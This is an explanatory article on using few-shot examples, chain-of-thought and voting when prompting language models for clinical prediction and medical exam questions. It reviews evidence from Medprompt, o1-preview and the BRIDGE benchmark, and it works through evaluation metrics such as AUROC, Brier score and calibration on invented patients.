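# Few-shot prompting and chain-of-thought for clinical prediction: which prompting choices help and what the evidence shows

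## What does it mean to predict a clinical outcome with a prompt?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. After training on a very large body of writing, it can assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in any passage. To write an answer, it picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and repeats. The passage it starts from is the prompt.

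Clinical prediction usually involves fitting a statistical model to the records of past patients whose outcomes are known, then applying it to new patients. With prompting, someone gives a trained language model a plain-language instruction and one patient's record, then reads the answer. The language model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, don't change, so any information about the task has to come from that training or from the prompt.

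### One patient, four prompts

Take an invented patient, a woman of 71 with pancreatic cancer who has just gone home after nine days in hospital. Her doctors want to know whether she is likely to die within 90 days, because the answer affects how soon they see her again and what they talk about when they do. A zero-shot prompt contains the instruction and her case, and nothing else:

> Read the discharge summary. Will this patient die within 90 days of leaving hospital? Answer Yes or No.
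>
> Summary: 71-year-old woman, pancreatic cancer with spread to the liver. Came in with fever and jaundice from a blocked bile duct stent. New stent and antibiotics, fever gone by day 4. Albumin 2.6 g/dL, 7 kg weight loss in two months, walks with help. Home with visiting nurse.
>
> Answer:

The prompt ends with "Answer:" so that the most likely next token is one of the two permitted words. Published prompts are similar. *DeVisE* (2025), a set of tests for medical language models, includes a prompt for predicting deaths in intensive care. It begins by telling the model that it is an expert in the task and ends by restricting the reply to 0 for survival or 1 for death.

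A few-shot prompt puts solved examples between the instruction and the case:

> Summary: 64-year-old man, colon cancer, tumour removed without complications. Eating normally, walks unaided. Home.
> Answer: No
>
> Summary: 78-year-old man, lung cancer, third pneumonia this year. Oxygen at rest, in bed most of the day. Nursing facility.
> Answer: Yes
>
> Summary: 71-year-old woman, pancreatic cancer with spread to the liver [and so on, as before]
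> Answer:

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the usual number of examples at two to five in *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians. Using real records as examples quickly makes the prompt long. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked the 90-day question about cancer patients. Adding five complete discharge summaries with their outcomes lengthened the prompt from about 2,700 tokens to about 16,000. Examples can also unintentionally suggest how common an outcome is. Half of the patients in the short prompt above died, compared with 16.1% of the cancer patients in Zhan and colleagues' study.

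For chain-of-thought, the writer changes the instruction, for example to "List what points towards death within 90 days and what points towards survival, then answer Yes or No." The model then writes a paragraph about the liver metastases, the low albumin and the cleared infection before answering, and uses that paragraph as part of the text from which it predicts the answer word. A few-shot prompt can include the same request, and its examples then usually show worked reasoning too. Developers train reasoning models to write such a passage without being asked.

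Ensembling runs the same prompt several times and takes the majority answer. The answers can differ because the model normally picks each token with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 it picks the most probable token every time, so repeating the run adds almost nothing. Liu and colleagues give the example of a 75-year-old woman with heart failure whose risk of returning to hospital within 30 days is rated "high" in four of five runs. They caution that the runs can agree because they share the model's bias.

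### Three kinds of task

Research on medical prompting covers tasks that differ in where the right answer comes from.

The correct answer to an exam question is in the answer key. The examiner writes the question so that its details lead a well-read candidate to one option. An exam version of the invented patient might describe her jaundice and weight loss and ask for the most likely diagnosis. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, the standard collection of such questions, which comes from professional medical board exams in English and Chinese. The English part has 12,723 questions. Recent benchmarks such as *Medmarks* (2026) use a version with four options per question and mark each answer right or wrong. The best method in the 2020 paper got 36.7% of the English questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. *Large language models encode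 clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) reported 67.6% with Flan-PaLM, a Google model. Medprompt, the best-known method for elaborate prompting in medicine, was developed through work on questions of this type.

Extraction means reading a fact or a category out of a note, such as whether the summary lists a blood thinner or where the patient went on leaving hospital. For the invented patient, the destination is "home with visiting nurse". The answer is in the note, so a person can check it in a few seconds. Most errors come from misreading the note or from unclear rules, for example about whether a drug that she stopped last month counts.

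A clinical prediction is about something that has not happened yet, so it cannot be checked until time has passed. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes the input as the patient's record as it stood at a chosen moment and a question about a later event, and the output as a probability. Two patients with identical summaries can have different outcomes, so even a perfect reader of the record will sometimes be wrong, and nobody knows in advance how often.

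Researchers most often predict death in hospital, a stay of more than seven days and readmission within 30 days. Some of these outcomes are much harder to predict than others. They usually measure performance with AUROC, which scores how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *MedJev* (2026), a zero-shot evaluation of medical decisions, the MedJev model scored 0.926 for death in hospital but only 0.65 to 0.69 for 30-day readmission. Models trained on the readmission task scored in the same range. Readmission depends on things that records hardly mention, such as who is at home and how the hospital arranges its beds, so these scores may be close to the best the data allow.

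Extraction and prediction sometimes overlap. Some discharge summaries record that the patient went to a hospice, a fact that can be extracted and that nearly settles the prediction of death. Of the 176 hospice patients in the test data of Zhan and colleagues, 149 died within 90 days. Excluding the hospice patients lowered the model's AUROC only slightly, from 0.858 to 0.840, because they made up just 3.1% of the records. Diagnosis falls between extraction and prediction. For example, a patient either has sepsis now or does not, but the laboratory values do not state the diagnosis directly.

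### What the model reads

Most of the studies draw on MIMIC, a family of databases from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the current generation, which covers people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019. The database holds records from routine care, namely laboratory values, prescriptions, billing codes for diagnoses, and bedside measurements from intensive care. It has since grown to some 365,000 people and 546,000 hospital stays, according to *M3*, a paper on querying the database in plain language. Researchers get access after completing a course and signing an agreement.

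The free text comes separately, in *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), which contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, with names and other identifying details replaced by three underscores. A discharge summary is a long narrative that a clinician writes at the end of a stay, covering why the patient came, what happened, and what to do next. Zhan and colleagues shortened summaries longer than 3,000 tokens to the first 2,000 and the last 1,000, reasoning that the hospital course and the discharge destination usually come at the end.

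Structured records are tables, so researchers convert them to text before giving them to a language model. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) used a template that begins with the patient's age, then lists blood pressure, oxygen saturation and about two dozen other values with their units. Performance depends a good deal on the format. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 zero-shot on predicting in-hospital death in MIMIC-IV. The model reached an AUROC of 0.976 from clinical notes. From structured records, it reached 0.74 with a plain prompt and 0.84 with a fuller one that added units, normal ranges and other information. Notes may have done better partly because a note from the same admission can hint at how the admission ended. The weaker results from structured records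 are still consistent with *GLoC-EHR* (2026), in which two zero-shot models reading structured records as text performed far worse than every model trained for the task.

MIMIC's data come from one Boston hospital, so a prompt that works well on its notes may not work on notes written in a different style elsewhere. The eICU database, which covers intensive care at 208 American hospitals, partly addresses this weakness for structured data.

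### Three ways to read out a risk

A Yes or No answer is of limited use to the invented patient's doctors. If a ward has twenty patients to call and time for only five, the staff need to rank them, so each patient needs a score.

One way is to look at the probability behind the answer word. At the point where the model is about to write Yes or No, it has already assigned a probability to each, and the score is the share that goes to Yes:

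risk = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front are different tokens, so the formula has to add up the probabilities of all the spellings of each answer. If the spellings of Yes total 0.36, those of No total 0.54, and the remaining 0.10 goes to other words, the score is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54) = 0.40. The method takes one run and gives finely graded scores, but it requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

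The prompt writer can also ask for a percentage. This works with any model, and the answer looks like what a clinician wants, but many patients get the same number and so can't be ranked against each other. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) had two models estimate the risk of death for 3,228 intensive-care patients, with reasoning switched off. Seven values accounted for 75.3% of the percentages from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and for 86.5% of those from the smaller Qwen3-14B. For the same patients, gpt-oss-120b produced only 55 different percentages but 1,375 different answer-word probabilities.

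The remaining way to get a score is to run the prompt many times and take the share of runs that answer Yes. Ten runs allow only eleven possible scores. When Jang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b reason before answering, this share ranked patients better than a single stated percentage only once they had collected about 30 responses per patient. A model that always gives the likelier outcome will also answer Yes in all ten runs for a patient whose true risk of death is 60%, so the share then measures the model's consistency rather than the patient's risk. Consistency is closer to what one wants for exam questions. When Singhal and colleagues took 41 answers per question and withheld the 45% of questions with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%. However, *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used agreement to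 measure confidence and found that even the best models it tested were overconfident.

Chain-of-thought interferes with the answer-word probability in particular. Once the model has written "this patient is likely to die", the next word is nearly certain. Jang and colleagues found that when gpt-oss-120b reasoned first, it gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.9998 for every patient, so the score was effectively just a Yes or a No.

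None of the three is a probability of death merely because it lies between 0 and 1. Gao and colleagues compared the answer-word probability with the stated percentage for sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure in 660 patients. Both ranked patients about as well as chance, with mean AUROCs of 0.499 and 0.509, and every answer-word probability fell between 0.323 and 0.337. They used Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, which are older models, and the AUROCs from later models above are much higher. Their distinction between the likelihood of a word and the likelihood of a disease still applies.

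### How to tell whether a prediction is any good

If 16 of 100 patients die, roughly the rate among the cancer patients above, the base rate of death is 16%. A rule that predicts survival for everyone would be correct for 84% of these patients, which is its accuracy, but it would miss every death.

Now let a model flag 36 patients as likely to die, and let 14 of them be among the 16 who do:

| | Died | Survived |
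|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 22 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 62 |

Its accuracy is (14 + 62) / 100, or 76%, which is worse than the 84% from predicting survival for every patient. Its sensitivity, the share of deaths it predicted correctly, is 14/16, or 0.875. Its specificity, the share of survivors it predicted correctly, is 62/84, or 0.74. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, or 0.81. Predicting survival for every patient has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as tossing a coin.

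Whether the model is the better tool depends on what happens after it flags a patient. Twenty-two false alarms do little harm if a flag means an earlier phone call, but serious harm if it means stopping chemotherapy. The numbers in this example are close to real ones. One zero-shot prompt tested by Zhan and colleagues flagged 36% of patients and was 75.1% accurate, while predicting survival for every patient would have been 83.6% accurate. Accuracy becomes less informative as the outcome becomes rarer. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues report that 2.1% of all hospital stays in MIMIC-IV and 11.6% of intensive-care stays ended in death in hospital, so predicting survival for everyone would be about 98% accurate for the first group and 88% for the second without any predictive skill.

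All of these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which a patient counts as flagged. AUROC does without one. It is the chance that a random patient who died has a higher score than a random patient who survived, and with five patients it can be worked out by hand:

| Patient | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | died |
| B | 0.70 | survived |
| C | 0.60 | died |
| D | 0.40 | survived |
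| E | 0.20 | survived |

Two deaths and three survivors make six pairs. A outscores B, D and E, which gives three correct pairs. C outscores D and E but not B, which gives two more. The AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it at 0.83. But a threshold of 0.5, which flagged A, B and C before, would then flag nobody.

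Halving the scores does spoil their calibration. Scores are calibrated when, for example, about 20 in 100 patients with a score of 0.20 go on to die. For exam questions, calibration has a slightly different meaning, used in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, which is that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To calculate expected calibration error, a common summary, researchers sort the scores into bins (Jang and colleagues use ten) and average the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies.

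The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average, over patients, of the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. For the five patients, it is (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.172. Halving the scores raises it to 0.193. Giving all five patients the base rate of 0.40 yields 0.24, which is the baseline for comparison because anyone who knows the base rate can achieve it.

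A model can rank patients well and still have a worse Brier score than a prediction based only on average death rates. The better of the two zero-shot prompts that Zhan and colleagues tried had an AUROC of 0.858 and a Brier score of 0.227 (lower is better). Giving every patient the death rate for their type of cancer would have scored about 0.13. The model's scores would have misled anyone who read them as each patient's percentage chance of dying.

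## Where does the case for elaborate prompting in medicine come from?

Most of the case for elaborate prompting in medicine rests on results from exam questions, and much of it on Medprompt, which Microsoft published in November 2023. At the time, many researchers assumed that a general language model needed extra medical training to match a specialist one.

Google's work supported that assumption. Singhal and colleagues assembled MultiMedQA, seven sets of medical questions, and reached their 67.6% on MedQA by combining examples, chain-of-thought and voting. When they took one answer per question, chain-of-thought did no better than ordinary examples. Taking 11 answers and keeping the most common one added more than 7 points on MedQA but lowered the score on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. Google's next model, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5% on MedQA after training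 on medical questions. Its prompts included worked examples by clinicians, and answering one question could take 44 calls to the model.

Meanwhile, a Microsoft group had tested GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, with deliberately basic prompts. With five fixed examples, it scored 81.4% on MedQA. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, then tested how far better prompts alone could raise the scores of the same family of models. Their method, Medprompt, scored 90.2%, the first result above 90% on MedQA. GPT-4 with Medprompt used five calls per question and got 9.8% of the questions wrong, 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2, which got 13.5% wrong.

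### How Medprompt answers a question

Before any test question arrives, an embedding model processes MedQA's 10,178 training questions, which have known answers. It turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that questions with similar content get similar lists. GPT-4 then answers every training question, writing out its reasoning first. If its answer doesn't match the key, the program discards the question, on the assumption that the reasoning can't be trusted. The remaining questions go into a pool, each with its embedding, GPT-4's reasoning and the answer.

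This filter doesn't need a clinician, but it lets through faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

Now suppose the test question is the exam version of the invented patient, the woman with jaundice and weight loss. The program embeds this question too and measures its distance from every question in the pool:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

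Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| is the length of a. Real embeddings are long lists of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with only two. The test question might be (3, 4) and a training question about bile duct cancer (4, 3), which puts them at distance 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. A training question about a sprained ankle at (4, −3) would be at distance 1 − 0/25, or 1. The five nearest questions go into the prompt with their reasoning and answers, followed by the test question. Because each example gives its reasoning before its answer, GPT-4 does the same.

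The last step deals with a quirk of multiple-choice tests. Language models tend to favour certain positions in a list of options whatever the options say, GPT-4 less than most. Medprompt therefore shuffles the options, asks again, and repeats this until it has five answers. Five invented runs for the woman with jaundice could look like this:

| Run | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D | Model picks |
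|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gallstone | Pancreatic cancer | Hepatitis | Cirrhosis | B, pancreatic cancer |
| 2 | Hepatitis | Gallstone | Cirrhosis | Pancreatic cancer | D, pancreatic cancer |
| 3 | Gallstone | Cirrhosis | Pancreatic cancer | Hepatitis | A, gallstone |
| 4 | Pancreatic cancer | Hepatitis | Gallstone | Cirrhosis | A, pancreatic cancer |
| 5 | Cirrhosis | Pancreatic cancer | Hepatitis | Gallstone | B, pancreatic cancer |

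The program counts votes by diagnosis rather than by letter, so pancreatic cancer wins four to one. An answer that the model chose only because of its place in the list would tend to lose votes when the options were shuffled. Shuffling also makes the five chains of reasoning differ more than random token choice alone would, and voting helps most when the chains don't all contain the same mistake.

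### Which parts did the work

To see what each part contributed, Nori, Lee and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that adds or removes components one at a time. They started from a bare prompt and added components. Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting*, the post that launched Medprompt, gives the score at each stage:

| Prompt | MedQA accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 81.7% | |
| Five random examples | 83.9% | +2.2 |
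| The same, with reasoning written by GPT-4 | 87.3% | +3.4 |
| Five similar examples in place of random ones | 88.4% | +1.1 |
| Shuffled options and a five-run vote | 90.2% | +1.8 |

The paper's text gives the gain from the shuffled vote as 2.2 points, but these scores imply 1.8. If 2.2 is right, retrieving similar cases added only about 0.7 points, rather than 1.1. Either way, it added the least, although it is the part of Medprompt that looks most like tailoring the prompt to the patient. A gain of 1.1 points is 14 questions out of 1,273. The sampling error on a single score near 88% is about 1.8 points either way. The comparison is more precise than that because both prompts were tested on the same questions, but one run on one exam is weak evidence for an effect of this size.

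Each component's share of the gain also depends on the order of testing, as Nori and colleagues warned. The share assigned to examples was whatever they added to a bare prompt. If reasoning had been added first, it might have produced correct answers to some of the same questions, leaving less for the examples to gain. A fairer method, which they mention but did not use, is to average each component's contribution over every possible order. With four components, that could mean running as many as sixteen combinations, and they ran five.

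The commonly cited gain from 81.4% to 90.2% was measured across two versions of GPT-4. The 81.4% comes from the first release, in March 2023, while Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, the November version, as *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) later explained. A zero-shot prompt scored 78.9% on the first release and 81.7% at the start of the ablation, so the newer model probably accounts for two or three of the 8.8 points. Within the ablation, Medprompt scored 6.3 points higher than a prompt with five random examples. Using more computation, with 20 examples and 11 runs, raised the score only from 90.2% to 90.6%, or about five more correct answers.

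Reasoning contributed more than any other single component, and who wrote it mattered. In a separate comparison, Nori, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4 five fixed examples and no vote. It scored 83.8% with the clinicians' reasoning from Med-PaLM 2 and 86.9% with reasoning it had written itself. The 83.8% is no better than the 83.9% reached in the ablation with random examples that had answers but no reasoning. The example questions differed, so this comparison is rough, but it is consistent with Singhal and colleagues' finding that adding chain-of-thought to Flan-PaLM gave no improvement.

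It is unclear why GPT-4's reasoning worked better. It was longer than the experts' and took smaller steps. The Microsoft group suggested that it suited the model's own strengths and weaknesses, or that the experts had built in assumptions that don't hold for every question. Since length and authorship changed together, the experiment can't separate these explanations. It did show that a team with labelled exam questions could do without clinicians to write the worked examples.

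That may hold only for large models. *Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous conference submission and so a weak source, tested the same components on Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model. The model scored highest, at 64.03%, when the prompt asked for reasoning and included no examples. Adding examples of any kind lowered its score.

Anyone who tries enough prompts on the same test will find one that suits it by luck. To guard against this, Nori, Lee and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each benchmark, the "eyes-off" split, and didn't look at it until they had finished designing Medprompt. Across nine benchmarks, Medprompt averaged 90.6% on the questions they had worked with and 91.3% on the hidden ones, and it scored higher on the hidden questions in six of the nine. So they had not tuned the prompt to particular questions. The split doesn't rule out that the questions were in GPT-4's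 training data, since the hidden 20% was as public as the rest. Members of the group had earlier checked for memorised questions and found no sign of them, but they accepted that such checks can't rule out memorisation.

### A reasoning model overtakes Medprompt

OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, in September 2024. Two months later the Microsoft group tested it on the same exams and found the elaborate prompt mostly unnecessary. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues reported that o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 Turbo with the full Medprompt method.

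Their results table labels the 96.0% as zero-shot. It seems to include voting, though. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*, the accompanying post, labels the same result a zero-shot ensemble. It puts the plain prompt at 94.9% and the gain from a 15-run vote at 1.1 points. A single answer to a one-sentence instruction therefore got about 95%, still well ahead of Medprompt. The post also gives the effect of each of Medprompt's older ingredients, in points above or below the plain prompt:

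| Exam | Plain prompt | Five random examples | Five similar examples | Vote over 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.9% | −1.4 | −2.2 | +1.1 |
| US licensing exam, sample questions | 94.0% | −0.4 | −0.3 | +2.0 |
| US licensing exam, self-assessment | 91.8% | −1.0 | −0.6 | +1.3 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 94.6% | −1.1 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 81.4% | 0.0 | +1.2 | +2.0 |
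| Japanese licensing exam, 2024 | 95.6% | +1.2 | +0.6 | +1.5 |

Voting helped on every exam. Adding examples, which Microsoft called its "most tried-and-true strategy", lowered the score on four of the six exams, whether the examples were chosen at random or for their similarity to the question. Similar examples lowered the score most on MedQA. The gains on the Japanese exam are small, since 1.2 points on a 275-question exam is about three questions. The 2.2-point loss on MedQA is about 28 questions.

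Nori and colleagues thought that several similar examples might have confused o1-preview, and pointed to OpenAI's advice that too much extra context can hurt. They couldn't check because OpenAI hides the model's reasoning. Part of the result has a simpler explanation. In 2023, Medprompt's examples mainly served to get GPT-4 to reason in a useful way, and o1-preview already did that without examples, so a longer prompt had little to add. Asking for more reasoning still helped slightly. On MedQA, o1-preview scored 95.1% with a prompt that told it to take its time and 94.3% with one that said speed was essential.

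The Japanese exam was a check on memorisation. Candidates sat it in February 2024, after the cut-off for o1-preview's training data, so the model can't have memorised the questions. It scored 95.6% with a plain prompt in Japanese, against a pass mark of around 80%, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of its MedQA score.

Medprompt could still be worth using when cost mattered. On all 1,273 MedQA questions, GPT-4o, a cheaper OpenAI model than o1-preview, scored about 88% with ordinary examples for roughly $5 and about 92% with Medprompt for roughly $50. o1-preview with a five-run vote reached 96% for roughly $500.

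### Exam scores in 2026

By 2026 the best models' MedQA scores were too close to tell the models apart. In October, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 set-ups of current models on all 1,273 questions. The prompt contained the question, its options and an instruction to return one letter. GPT-6.1 Sol, set to low reasoning effort, got 96.86%, less than a point above o1-preview's result two years earlier. Raising the reasoning effort of three other models changed their scores by between −0.94 and +1.34 points, and none of the changes was statistically reliable. There may be little left to gain, since Google researchers had found that some MedQA questions are ambiguous, lack information or have the wrong answer in the key.

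Smaller models have caught up with Medprompt as well. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave fourteen models the same prompt. Qwen 3.5 9B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware, scored 91.9% on MedQA, more than GPT-4 did in 2023 with similar examples, written reasoning and a vote over five answers. The best models reached 94.7%, which leaves little room for improvement on these licensing-exam questions. The other two benchmarks leave more room. The best score on MedMCQA was 83.8%, short of the 90% that human experts get, and the best on PubMedQA was 81.6%, barely above GPT-4's 81.2% from 2023.

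The prompt and test set-up still affect some models' scores. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), which instructed models to output only the answer letter, GPT-5.4 scored 92.07% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87.43%. GPT-4o scored 84.4% with a zero-shot prompt in the o1-preview study, 88.8% in *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (2025) and about 91.0% in *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026). That spread is as large as Medprompt's gain over plain examples, though the studies may also have used different versions of the model. For GPT-5, the last two studies report nearly the same score, at 95.6% and 95.84%.

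### What the exams left untested

The Microsoft group tested Medprompt only on multiple-choice questions whose answers examiners had already settled. It left out the MultiMedQA questions from the public that call for free-text replies. It also tested Medprompt outside medicine, on exams in subjects such as law, philosophy, accounting and electrical engineering, plus two sets of nursing questions. The average gain over a zero-shot prompt there was 7.3 points, almost the same as the 7.1 on the medical exams. This is good evidence that the recipe carries over from one subject to another, but the tests didn't cover tasks other than exams.

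Answer options substantially raise models' scores on medical exam questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed them from 2,576 questions and had another model mark the free-text answers. Mean accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. A worked example in the Medprompt paper shows how options can help. The question asks which muscle would best correct a rib problem in a marathon runner. GPT-4 reasoned that the main muscle was the internal intercostal, found that it wasn't among the options, and chose pectoralis minor, the correct answer. Without the list it would presumably have stopped at its first answer. Some of the 31-point fall must come from questions like this one, which make full sense only with their options, so the fall overstates the gaps in the models' knowledge. But a patient's record doesn't list candidate diagnoses, so a model working from one doesn't get this help.

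Nori, Lee and colleagues wrote that strong results with Medprompt "cannot be taken to demonstrate real-world efficacy" in healthcare, and that they had not tested their ideas for adapting it beyond multiple choice. For free-text answers, for example, they suggested choosing the answer whose embedding is closest to all the others instead of taking a vote. The 2024 post repeated the caution and called for studies in realistic clinical settings. Other researchers have since tried Medprompt on clinical decisions.

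The recipe might not work well for a prediction such as whether a cancer patient will die within 90 days, the question from the previous section. Shuffling the answer options does very little when the only options are Yes and No. A vote over five runs can produce at most six different scores, too few to rank a ward's patients.

Filtering GPT-4's reasoning by whether its answer was correct suits exams better than clinical prediction. In an exam, a wrong answer is a fair sign of bad reasoning, because the question contains enough information to reach the right one. But a patient with early cancer and good blood results may die of a pulmonary embolism three weeks later, even if the reasoning behind a prediction of survival was sound. The filter would discard her example, along with that of every other patient whose outcome was unlikely. The remaining examples would be those whose outcomes the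 model predicted correctly, which would make death look more predictable than it is.

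## Do labelled examples in the prompt help, and how many are enough?

Five random examples raised GPT-4's score on exam questions by about two points, but a year later they lowered o1-preview's score on most exams. Examples can help more with clinical text, because the people who label it follow rules that a model can't predict.

### What an example can convey

Suppose a hospital wants to find every patient who went home on a blood thinner. The prompt asks the question and shows one solved case:

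> Summary: 80-year-old man, irregular heartbeat, bleeding stomach ulcer. Apixaban stopped on day 1, clinic to review in six weeks. Home.
> Answer: No

The example shows the format, which is one word with no explanation. It shows one of the two allowed answers, and a second example is needed to show the other. It also shows this hospital's labelling rule, which is not to count a drug that the doctors have paused. Another hospital might count it, since the man could be taking it again in six weeks. The example also links an input to an answer, here "apixaban stopped" to No.

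A one-sentence instruction such as "Answer Yes or No, and count only drugs the patient takes home" could convey most of this, but whoever writes it has to notice the ambiguity first. Labelled cases contain the convention even if nobody has ever written it down. However, a single case fits several rules. From this case, a model might conclude that paused drugs don't count, or that patients with a recent bleed don't.

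The link between input and answer matters differently for prediction than for extraction. A model that learned in training what apixaban is needs very little help to spot it, but predicting whether a patient will die within 90 days requires knowing how much each finding raises the risk, and five example patients contain almost no information about that. At the 16.1% death rate among Zhan and colleagues' cancer patients, five patients drawn at random would include no deaths about 42% of the time.

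*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) suggested that the link between the examples and their correct answers hardly mattered, even for simple tasks. The experiment replaced the correct answers with answers drawn at random from the allowed set. Across twelve models, including GPT-3, accuracy fell only slightly and stayed above the zero-shot level. Removing the examples' format lowered accuracy much more. Examples seemed to work mainly by showing the model what kind of text to expect and what kind of answer to give.

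The result has not held up as a general rule. It came from general tasks, such as judging sentiment, where the models had already learned in training which labels fit which texts. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) then reversed the labels, so that examples marked positive texts as negative. Small models mostly kept to what they had learned, while larger ones could follow the reversed labels, according to the summary in *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025). A hospital that copies labels from its billing codes into a prompt therefore can't count on a large model to ignore the wrong ones.

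### Ninety-five models on clinical text

The broadest evidence on clinical text comes from *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. Of these tasks, 68 use health-record notes or clinical case reports, and 19 use online exchanges between patients and doctors. The tasks include finding drug names, assigning billing codes, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and summarising a hospital stay. For each dataset, the team drew five cases at random from outside the test set and showed each model the same five before every test case.

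Each model's score runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of one measure per task. Adding five examples to the prompt raised the scores of 91 of the 95 models, and 64 of them improved by more than 20% relative to their zero-shot score.

| Model | Zero-shot | Five random examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.8 | 55.5 | +11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 53.4 | +8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 52.6 | +8.4 |
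| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 51.4 | +7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0 | 43.5 | +14.5 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 14.2 | 33.1 | +18.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37.2 | 39.0 | +1.8 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 19.8 | 13.0 | −6.8 |

These gains are far larger than the sampling error, which is under one point either way for Gemini 1.5 Pro. That error covers only the choice of test cases. A different set of five examples would have changed the score on any single task, perhaps by a lot, but averaging over 87 tasks evens out much of that variation.

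The four models whose scores fell with examples are all reasoning models with 20 billion parameters or fewer. Larger reasoning models improved, but usually less than non-reasoning models. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, allows a cleaner comparison because the same model can run with reasoning on or off. Without examples, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 40.0 with reasoning and 33.9 without it. With five examples, it scored 45.2 with reasoning and 45.5 without it. Across all eight sizes, reasoning added 1.7 to 6.1 points when the prompt had no examples, but with examples the versions without reasoning did as well or slightly better.

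Examples and reasoning therefore seem to provide some of the same benefit. Perhaps a reasoning model uses part of its reasoning to work out what form the answer should take, which examples show directly. If so, current models, most of which reason by default, should gain less from examples than the headline figures suggest. The newest of the 95 models came out in September 2025.

Wu and colleagues used short, untuned instructions, though they took the wording from the datasets' annotation guidelines where they could. More careful instructions might have produced some of the gain without examples.

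### How much of the gain is better reading?

The BRIDGE average mixes several kinds of score, some of which depend on correct form as well as correct content. Classification is scored by accuracy and extraction by F1, which combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of true items that the model found. An extracted item counts only if its attributes are also correct, such as whether a drug is current or stopped.

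Question answering and summaries are scored with ROUGE, which measures how many of a reference answer's words reappear, singly, in pairs and in sequence. For the invented cancer patient from earlier, the reference answer for where she went is "Home with visiting nurse". A model that answers in exactly those words gets 1. Another answers, "The patient was discharged to her home, where a visiting nurse will see her." Three of the four reference words reappear in the right order, but only one of the three word pairs does, so the score is (3/4 + 1/3 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.61. Both answers are correct. An example written in the style of the reference answers would close the gap without making the model any better at reading.

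Unreadable answers have a similar effect. When a classification answer didn't follow the required format, Wu and colleagues' scoring script replaced it with a random label. Suppose a model gets 80% of yes/no questions right but gives half its answers in paragraphs the script can't parse. Its score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.65. Examples that get it to reply in one word would bring the score back to 0.80. The penalty is heavier in extraction, where an unreadable answer counts as empty. A model with an F1 of 0.80 on its readable answers would drop to about 0.53 if half its answers were unreadable.

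This probably explains the largest gains in BRIDGE. Without examples, OpenBioLLM-8B scored 0.7 out of 100 on finding named items in text and 63.6 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model that can judge that can surely recognise a drug name, so its near-zero score on finding named items must come mostly from not producing the list in the required form. Wu and colleagues found that several smaller and medical models often gave invalid answers, and they suspect that these models were trained on too few kinds of instruction.

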